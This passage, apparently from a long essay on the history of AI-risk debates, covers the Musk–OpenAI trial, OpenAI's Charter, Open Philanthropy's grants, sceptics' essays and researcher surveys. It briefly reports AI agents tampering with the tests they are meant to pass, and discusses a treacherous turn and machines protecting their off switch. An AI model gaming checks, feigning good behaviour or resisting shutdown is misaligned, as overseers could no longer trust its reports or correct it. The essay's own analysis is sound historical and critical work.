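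Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's origin in court on 28 April 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified about a 2015 argument over AI with Google co-founder Larry Page. Page predicted a utopia, and Musk thought he was not taking the risks seriously. Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

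This is Musk's version of a quarrel at least ten years old, given in a lawsuit in which he was asking for more than $150 billion. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, dates the quarrel to 2013. The emails also show that Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk, so the quarrel may well explain why Musk agreed to it, but not why Altman proposed it.

Musk's suit accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the non-profit mission. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had lost a struggle for control and now owned a competitor. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether the founders meant what they wrote about safety. The jury's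 role was advisory, but DW reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that building safe AGI required having the best AI results every year. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI might cost less than $10 billion, but OpenAI's donors had given far less than that. The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should run it. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Musk testified that later investors would have diluted his majority.

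Brockman and Sutskever answered Musk with the argument that had brought them together. They reminded him that he feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", and said it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. Altman gave the same reason at the trial, testifying that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI.

Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. KTVU's *Live updates* records testimony about that month's staff meeting from Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher. Achiam said Musk seemed to want to "race towards AGI" because he was afraid of what someone else would do with it. Achiam told him this was unsafe, and Musk called him a jackass. Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a golden jackass trophy, with an inscription that he should never stop being a jackass for safety. Achiam owns a stake in OpenAI worth more than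 $50 million and had reason to make its opponent look reckless. But the same fear appears in the founders' emails, and Altman and Sutskever had acted on it too.

### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans" at most economically valuable work, and gives OpenAI's mission as making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about a race in the late stages of development that would leave no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that had compatible values and a concern for safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

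Companies rarely offer to give up to a competitor, and OpenAI's promise to do so directly addressed the danger of a race. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was to building AGI. In the same document, OpenAI committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI because it thought advocating safety would not be enough. Until a rival met its conditions, OpenAI had to keep up with the leaders, and any rival that reasoned the same way would have to keep up with OpenAI.

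### Did the warnings help start the race?

In *Should AI Be Open?*, published six days after OpenAI's announcement, Alexander (2015) shared the founders' fears but criticised their plan to make OpenAI's work freely available. Altman and Musk had explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought many AIs would probably be better than a few. Altman said that most people are good and collectively contain the bad ones, and that many AIs could likewise stop an occasional bad actor. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, perhaps in the hands of a "Dr. Evil".

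Alexander replied that perhaps nobody could use such a machine, whether for good or evil. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who spends years testing her AI, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral works faster, so Dr. Good can win only if she starts well ahead, for instance because the best researchers have joined her. Openness removes that lead, because Dr. Amoral downloads her published results and switches the machine on while she is still testing.

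Alexander acknowledged that his argument depended on a fast takeoff and an AI that is hard to control. If AI advanced slowly and stayed easy to control, he thought OpenAI's plan made more sense, but the monopoly it was meant to prevent would be a fairly mild danger. People had once feared Microsoft's dominance, but competitors overtook it. He was unsure what the founders knew that he didn't, and suspected that they had started OpenAI out of desperation because careless teams were already moving so fast.

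On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court record sent Musk Alexander's essay. Musk forwarded it to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was the right strategy for now, at least for recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup". The founders had accepted a good part of Alexander's argument almost immediately, though only three weeks earlier Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. They were partly open about the change. In March, Brockman drafted a statement for *Wired* saying that OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology later.

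Keeping results secret solves only part of the problem, because a secretive laboratory can still make its rivals hurry. The May 2015 email is the best evidence that the warnings contributed to a race, since Altman wanted to build AGI before Google did because he thought it was dangerous and inevitable. The same pattern had appeared before Bostrom's book. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. The pattern appeared again when Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, another company that builds advanced AI despite concerns about its dangers.

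The warnings may not be to blame, because the competition had begun without them. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, months before *Superintelligence* came out, and deep learning was already making money. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's 15,000 to 20,000, so OpenAI's 600 were less than 1 per cent of Google's. Altman and Musk were also ambitious enough that they might have started an AI company for another reason.

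But according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training a language model then took only a handful of GPUs, and a university could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to GPT. OpenAI made it in 2018. Someone else would presumably have made it eventually, but nobody can tell how much later, or whether Google would have released a chatbot as early as OpenAI did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the largest technology companies greatly increased their spending on AI.

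The warnings very probably added a serious competitor to AGI development, which had already begun. Their effect on when AGI arrives is much less certain. Even if Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, a fearful founder can still increase the danger, because each extra competitor makes it harder for the others to slow down. Musk made much the same argument to the state governors in 2017, saying that one firm could not pause alone.

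### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2007, Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities based on the strength of their evidence. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky first heard about AI risk from MIRI's supporters, also in 2007. He found the idea fascinating, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI, and he assumed that experts had good objections they weren't bothering to state.

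In 2012 Karnofsky published his best guess at such an objection. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which chooses actions and carries them out. Karnofsky thought engineers could instead build a tool, which works out an answer and leaves people to act on it. He also rejected an argument he had heard from many of MIRI's supporters, that even a tiny chance of success would make MIRI the best charity because its goal was so important. MIRI itself consistently opposed arguments of that type.

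Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how this happened. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and began to suspect that their colleagues were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious, rather than holding a hidden objection. In January 2014, before the book came out, he and his colleagues began a formal review.

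Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" came from *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed there was a value alignment problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his distinction between tools and agents.

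The reception of Bostrom's book seems to have persuaded Karnofsky more than its arguments did. If experts had a decisive objection, such a famous book should have drawn it out. Reports from the Puerto Rico meeting strengthened his view. He concluded that he had been wrong to guess that experts had strong unstated objections, though he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. Technical progress also mattered, because reinforcement learning made agents look easier to build than tools, and neural networks were hard to inspect.

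Karnofsky explained well why experts' silence should not count heavily against an argument they have never examined. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. But if so, Russell's agreement, which Karnofsky listed among his reasons for changing his mind, should also count for less. Critics' failure to refute Bostrom also did not show that Bostrom was right. Karnofsky acknowledged that he might have been wrong to change his mind.

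### The 2015 review and the grants

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) reported the results of the formal review. It recommended *Superintelligence*, without endorsing all of its arguments, and Tim Urban's posts as a shorter alternative. The reviewers had also looked for good arguments against preparing for the risk. They took the *Edge.org* discussion of the book as representative and found its objections "largely unconvincing", partly because many critics wrote about conscious machines with hostile emotions, whereas Bostrom had described a machine faithfully pursuing a bad goal.

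The reviewers went beyond Bostrom's arguments. They thought narrow AI might transform the world before any general agent existed, and that a badly designed AI might tamper with its own reward and do little else. They were also unsure how sudden a takeoff would be, because chess programs had improved slowly. Amodei, who advised the project while working at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that a military advantage from AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence, and that this might be one of the least studied serious risks.

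Open Philanthropy also lists the senior computer scientists its staff consulted between February and April 2014, before the book made the subject popular. They were Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, who had sat on the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

The review's argument about the 2015 open letter was weaker. The reviewers could not tell whether the signatories were worried about losing control of AI. The reviewers wrote that if the signatories were worried, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they were not, they had signed without thinking about the question, which was also a reason for concern. The letter would have supported the same conclusion either way, so it was not evidence for that conclusion.

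Musk's gift and the attention that followed the book made Karnofsky wonder whether the field still needed his money. Open Philanthropy decided that it did, joined the Future of Life Institute's first grant round in 2015, and started its own programme in 2016. By 2023 it had granted $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff. In 2015, MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year. The grants funded research, fellowships, conferences and new organisations, and supported MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Karnofsky called his change of mind "a major factor" in the decision to fund this work. The claim is credible because his organisation deliberately gave its leaders' judgment great weight. This is therefore one of the clearest cases in which a text from these years helped to direct a large amount of money.

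The most disputed grant was the $30 million that Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI in 2017, about four-fifths of what Musk had given. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Critics argue that the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous technology. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly sooner, so the grant hardly affected its progress but gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. But the easier it was for OpenAI to replace the money, the less influence it had to offer in return. Karnofsky's board seat did give Open Philanthropy real influence, but there is no record of what OpenAI would have done without him.

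### Ahmed and colleagues on how the field grew

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues study what such funding helped to build. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. She then notices that the community that influenced her choices is also shaping how companies and governments think about AI.

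This system could expand quickly with more money. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many of the community's organisations and media projects. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

Karnofsky's account supports part of what Ahmed and colleagues argue. He wrote that as he came to think better of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, he became more inclined to believe that its members had reasoned carefully about AI. The same few people also took part in many of the field's decisions. Amodei and Karnofsky both read drafts of Altman's posts. Amodei then advised Open Philanthropy, co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, helped assess MIRI's research and led safety work at OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, another of Altman's early readers, moved from running MIRI to a job at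 GiveWell. Agreement among these organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected ones would be. But a new field with few specialists would probably have this much overlap even if its arguments were right, so the overlap does not show that they are wrong.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) combines Ahmed's study with an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's intellectual roots connect it to eugenics. The history of an idea can't settle whether people could control a superintelligence. The paper is stronger on power, where it argues that AI companies write their own safety frameworks without any democratic process. The editors of the journal issue that included Ahmed's study raise a related concern in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists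 can say in their own publications.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts Ahmed and colleagues' description of a close-knit community that relies on trust and reputation, but objects that they set no standards for its research. The paper proposes some, including publicly sharing research materials and disclosing the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders can check a claim without knowing or trusting the person who made it.

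## The sceptics' essays and the surveys of AI researchers

*Superintelligence* influenced Altman and Karnofsky, but many AI researchers and technology writers remained unconvinced. Between 2014 and 2017, several of them explained why in essays, talks and interviews for the same general readers who had seen the warnings. Some thought dangerous AI was too remote to study, some thought "superintelligence" was a confused notion, and some distrusted the motives of people who believed in it. Both sides also said that most AI researchers agreed with them, and surveys of the field did less to settle the question than either side hoped.

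### Too far off to matter

Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most quoted objection. In a February 2015 interview, Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars one day, and pollution might then kill them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. Fortune reported in 2016 that he didn't object to other people forming committees on the subject but didn't want to sit on one.

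Ng claimed both that the danger is distant and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. Distance alone is little reason to delay, as the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* had already argued in 2014. It expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did, and doubted that it would arrive within two decades, but argued that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. Russell made the same point in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), writing that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng had chosen the wrong comparison with Mars. Since people were already spending heavily on more capable AI, a better one was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

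Ng's other claim was harder to answer in early 2015, when an ordinary machine learning researcher could do very little about superintelligence. It became much weaker in June 2016, when Amodei and colleagues published experiments that anyone in the field could run. His dates now look the least plausible of his claims, because AI agents already finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But fast progress is also bad news for the World Economic Forum's writers, because if safety needs several decades of work, there may not be time to do it.

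Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a founder of the robot maker iRobot, used *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) to give a fuller account of why people expect too much too soon. One mistake is to assume that a machine that performs a task understands what a person would need to understand to do it. A program at the time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", but it could not answer questions about a Frisbee's shape or whether anyone can eat one. Another mistake is to extend an exponential curve without asking what drives it. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes of music in 2002 and 160 in 2007. Doubling every year for another ten years would have produced 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone of 2017 had 256, because 160 was already enough for any reasonable person's music.

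Brooks's other points bear more directly on Bostrom. Brooks wrote that if someone showed Isaac Newton an iPhone, Newton would not know its limits and might think it could run for ever or turn lead into gold. He thought people who told him he underestimated AGI were in the same position, making claims about an unknown machine that nobody could refute. He also complained that they imagined the future as Hollywood does, with one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that less intelligent and less belligerent machines would come long before any evil superintelligence, and merely grumpy or annoying ones before those. By the time a superintelligence could arrive, people would have plenty of experience and would have changed both the world and the machines.

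This is a good argument against a sudden takeoff, since AI has arrived as a long series of flawed products whose faults researchers could study. But it doesn't address Bostrom's treacherous turn, the possibility that weak machines behave well only because they are weak. In that case, people would learn the wrong lesson from their experience with them.

Brooks has published annual reviews of the dated forecasts he made on 1 January 2018, which few people on either side have done. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) asked whether he had seen language models coming and answered "No and yes". He had predicted that a big new thing would appear in 2023 or later and that someone had already written the key paper, but he had no idea that it would be language models. I think he marks himself generously, because he forecast the next big thing "beyond deep learning" (Brooks, 2026,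 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*), and language models are deep learning. Current chatbots can also answer his questions about Frisbees.

His forecasts about physical machines have been much more accurate. He predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028, and in mid-2026 he still knew of no reliable demonstration of even one. Brooks's essay had explained why hardware is slow to spread, noting that the US Air Force was still flying bombers built in the early 1960s and that new factories still ran on a type of controller introduced in 1968. This is somewhat reassuring about an AI that needs robots and factories, but less so about one that works through computer networks, because, as Brooks pointed out, a new copy of a program costs almost nothing.

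### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the scale on which Bostrom had placed the mouse, the village idiot and Einstein. In his essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", Kelly (2017) asked readers to rank a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and several other animals by intelligence. Nobody can, because intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He therefore considered "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase.

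He added that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that did everything would do each thing worse than a specialised one. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, different machines beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. He also saw no reason to think that the limit of intelligence was far above the human level, or above it at all.

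The most direct reply to Kelly was *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre. It pointed out that all of Kelly's claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, since a machine needn't be human-like or unlimited to outperform people. The post gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major league centre fielder is still better than the post's author at all of them. Russell thought even this reply conceded too much. He argued that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so people are not smarter than chimpanzees by Kelly's standard, but this does not protect chimpanzees from people.

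Both replies successfully challenge the word "meaningless", but neither supports the idea of a short step from village idiot to Einstein. Princeton CITP concluded that if there are many abilities, machines will overtake people gradually, in one ability after another, and this is roughly what has happened. But Kelly was wrong to expect specialised machines to stay ahead. The same general-purpose model can now write an essay, debug a program and prove a theorem, though it may still fail at something a child finds easy.

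Kelly also asked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Ray Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponential progress in those inputs adds levels at a steady rate. In symbols, if the level L is the logarithm of the effort E, and E = e^(gt), then L = gt, a straight line. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, but that conclusion depends on how much more capable each level makes a machine, which nobody knew. The same straight line would result whether one more level meant a slightly better chess player or a machine that can do its makers' jobs.

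His last objection was to what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that no machine could work out how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the answer isn't in them and experiments on cells take time. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint about Urban's 90-minute leap to superintelligence. The objection remains a strong reason to doubt sudden cures and stories in which a machine designs perfect nanobots in an afternoon. It matters less in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its own work without slow physical experiments.

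### A wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker thought the warnings confused being clever with wanting power. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), a collection of short essays, he wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He argued that intelligence finds the means to a goal but does not supply the goal. In a later extract, Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, he compared the fear to a worry that jet planes, having surpassed eagles, would swoop down and seize our cattle. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, often said something similar. According to Russell, LeCun held that machines would have no jealousy or instinct for self-preservation unless people built these in.

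Pinker's premise is practically Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are separate. A reply to a similar charge in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists noted that writers on AI safety constantly warn against attributing human psychology to machines. Pinker concluded that a machine without a lust for power is no threat, but Bostrom and Russell argued that it could still be one, because control over resources and its own off switch helps with almost any goal.

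Brooks also didn't believe that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals and yet fail to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand the trouble but not count it as a problem, because nobody had made avoiding it part of the goal. Making a program more capable doesn't change its goal, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to certain addresses.

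Russell went too far, though, when he wrote that machines would acquire these drives whatever goal people gave them. AlphaGo was built to win at Go and never protected its off switch, because its plans covered only the Go board. His argument applies only to a machine that plans over the real world and includes itself in the plan. Nobody had one in 2015, and LeCun could reasonably say that people might choose not to build one. Companies have since chosen to build agents that plan and act on computers. Some of these tamper with the tests they are supposed to pass, although nobody designed them to cheat. That supports Russell's general point that machines may pursue a goal by means people don't want, but cheating on a test is far less extreme than seizing power.

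Pinker also expected good engineering to keep AI safe. Progress was slow, he wrote, and there would be time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage". When he later credited the "culture of safety in advanced societies" with preventing disasters, Russell cited Chernobyl and Fukushima as counterexamples. He added that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out what might go wrong, which was what Pinker was objecting to.

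### A flattering idea

Some critics focused more on why the argument appealed to people in technology than on whether it was sound. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, did so in a humorous 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He thought the idea attracted clever people because it made cleverness the most powerful force in the universe, and he compared it to a religion. He also disputed the argument itself, saying that Einstein was far more intelligent than a cat but could not have used that intelligence to talk one into a carrier. Cegłowski added that if a chain of plausible steps leads people to very strange beliefs and behaviour, an onlooker may distrust it without finding the faulty step.

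In a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed one of Musk's favourite examples, an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies already pursue growth this single-mindedly, with no thought for the damage. He suggested that their founders feared superintelligence because they couldn't imagine an intelligence that worked any other way.

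Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, had made the religious comparison two years before Cegłowski. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) argued that the useful techniques and the mythology around them were different things that unfortunately shared a name. The mythology had a day of reckoning and an all-powerful being, and like some older religions it served a priesthood. Lanier's best example was automatic translation, which relies on phrases taken daily from millions of human translators, who don't know about it and receive nothing for it. Calling the result an artificial intelligence hides their contribution and lets the owners say "They're helping the AI" while keeping the money themselves.

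None of this shows whether a superintelligence would be controllable. People can believe true things for vain reasons, and the motives of those who dismiss the risk can be questioned too. Russell suspected AI researchers of tribalism. He noted that a 2016 report from Stanford's AI100 project had called superhuman robots probably impossible without giving a reason, despite rapid progress in the field. He thought the report was a defence of AI against a perceived attack.

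Chiang's comparison supports the argument of the people he was criticising. If companies staffed by decent people can do great damage by pursuing a badly chosen measure, then malice isn't necessary, and a more capable system with the same fault would be worse. Chiang did show that the problem is not new and can arise before AGI.

Lanier's point about unpaid work has become far more important than it was in 2014. Companies have since trained language models on huge amounts of other people's writing, and authors and newspapers have sued them over it. His argument about weapons is weaker. He said that if somebody invented a cheap, printable assassination drone, it would make no difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI sent it out. He thought the danger was the drone, so society should control the device and forget about the algorithm. That is sensible advice about drones, but police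 can't arrest an AI as they can a teenager, and an AI that plans well could look for other devices that nobody had thought to control.

### Harm in the present

Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied the social effects of AI, wrote in a June 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", that machine learning was already discriminating against people. Software that courts used to predict reoffending, for example, wrongly marked black defendants as likely future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. Crawford did not argue that superintelligence was impossible. She wrote that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men, and suggested that a machine predator might be the biggest threat to them because they had so little to fear from the systems already in use.

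Her objection could hold even if Bostrom was right about everything, because attention is limited and people already being harmed have a claim on it. It also explained, as the dispute over dates did not, why people who used the same technology could disagree so sharply about which of its dangers was urgent.

Later critics turned this into a broader claim about who benefits. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument. Talk of existential risk, on this account, has four effects:

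- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies get to steer the public conversation towards the future.
- Politicians write laws about future AI.

The argument is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues found the links weak. Investment did soar after ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation, and it also explains why more people became worried. More money could in principle pay for work on both kinds of harm. One of the paper's main authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in this conclusion, though the point about ChatGPT is fair.

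Experiments on ordinary readers have not found the distraction that critics feared. But Crawford's complaint was mostly about newspapers, companies and officials, and what matters for them is how they would otherwise have spent the time and money. The accident research of 2016 suggests that they don't always have to choose between present and future problems. A designer who learns why a system does something nobody intended can apply that knowledge to a biased program as well as a powerful one.

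### Asking the researchers

Both sides listed eminent supporters. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* quoted several prominent researchers in response to Gates's warning. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* responded to another sceptic's list with its own list of professors and industry scientists who had spoken of a near-term singularity or extreme risk from superintelligence. Such lists can't show what most researchers think, because the people who compile them choose the names.

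In 2012 and 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to about 550 people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human", because they thought familiar terms such as "human-level AI" would put some people off. The median answers for the years by which the probability of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, provided that no disaster interrupted science, were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The answers varied a good deal between the four groups they approached.

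| Group | Replies | Even odds by (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
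| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from the two conference groups, whose meetings Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. People who attend a conference on AGI presumably think that AGI is worth pursuing, and they pulled the overall median down to 2040, when in every other group it was 2048 or later. Of these attendees, 46 per cent thought that copying a human brain in software might contribute a lot to such a machine, but none of the most-cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom's headline figure, a 31 per cent chance that the outcome would be bad or extremely bad, falls to 21 per cent among the most-cited authors. That is still high for people with no connection to Bostrom, but it is based on 29 replies.

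Sceptics may also have declined to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias in who replied, they pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more responses. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three responses were too few to show much.

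In 2016, Oren Etzioni ran a rival poll with one question, asking fellows of the AAAI, the profession's main society, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from 80 replies, a response rate of 41 per cent. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never". Etzioni considered anything over 25 years to be beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he reported that 92.5 per cent of respondents did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. His article appeared under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligence was a threat to humanity.

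Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was certainly worried. They suggested that the headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked about harm, and that more than half of his most-cited respondents gave at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. They also rejected Etzioni's claim that Bostrom's case relied on these surveys, since Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on an imminent breakthrough and thought his respondents' dates were too early.

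Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case in this exchange, but they overstated their evidence. More than half of 29 people can be as few as 15. They also called the two surveys entirely consistent, although a quarter of Etzioni's fellows said "never" and only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that the machine they were asked about would never have a 50 per cent chance of existing. The questions differed, though, and superintelligence, which Etzioni asked about, is a much higher bar. Etzioni replied politely that November, apologising for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreeing that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

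### How the wording changed the answer

Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on Bostrom's book, and four colleagues ran the best survey of the period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They contacted every researcher who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, left the subject out of the invitation, and paid people to take part. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied. Slate Star Codex approved of the sample because, unlike Bostrom's, it did not rely on people from "weird futurist conferences". The respondents were somewhat younger and less cited than those who ignored the invitation, but neither age nor citations made much difference to their forecasts.

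Grace and colleagues set a stricter test than Müller and Bostrom, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, the AI researchers they surveyed gave this even odds within 45 years. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about every *occupation* instead, and those respondents gave even odds within 122 years. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet the two forecasts were 77 years apart.

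| What had to happen | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 123 people at a Dartmouth conference, 2006 | More than 50 years, 41%; never, 41% |
| Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 170 people, 2012–13 | Even odds by 2040 |
| People achieve superintelligence | 80 AAAI fellows, 2016 | More than 25 years, 67.5%; never, 25% |
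| Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Most of the 352 researchers, 2016 | Even odds in 45 years |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | The rest of the 352 | Even odds in 122 years |

Smaller changes to the question also affected the forecasts. Some respondents were asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50 per cent, and others for the probability by a given year. In the regression that Grace and colleagues report, those who named a year gave dates almost 30 per cent sooner. Where respondents had studied made a larger difference. Researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74.

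Both sides could cite the survey's results on danger. Grace and colleagues showed respondents an excerpt from Russell's reply to Lanier on *Edge.org*, which explains why a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong goal might be dangerous. Seventy per cent thought it raised at least a moderately important problem, and 11 per cent said the problem was not real. But 63 per cent thought working on the problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to put more effort into reducing AI's risks, and 12 per cent wanted less.

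The surveys suggest that most researchers thought the risk was real but unlikely, and that working on it was not their job. Etzioni could have cited the 63 per cent in support of his view, and Russell the 70 per cent, but either would have had to leave out the other figure to claim that the field agreed with him.

Expert forecasts of timing are not worth very much, and some of those that Grace and colleagues collected can now be checked. The researchers were too pessimistic about work done on a computer. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in about 10 years and simple, readable sorting programs in about 8, and language models did both sooner. They expected publishable mathematics research to take 43 years, until about 2059. AI systems have already proved some of the most famous open conjectures, although the milestone also required the machine to devise the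 theorems itself. If Brooks is right about robots, the researchers were too optimistic about manual work, since they expected a machine to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant in less than six years.

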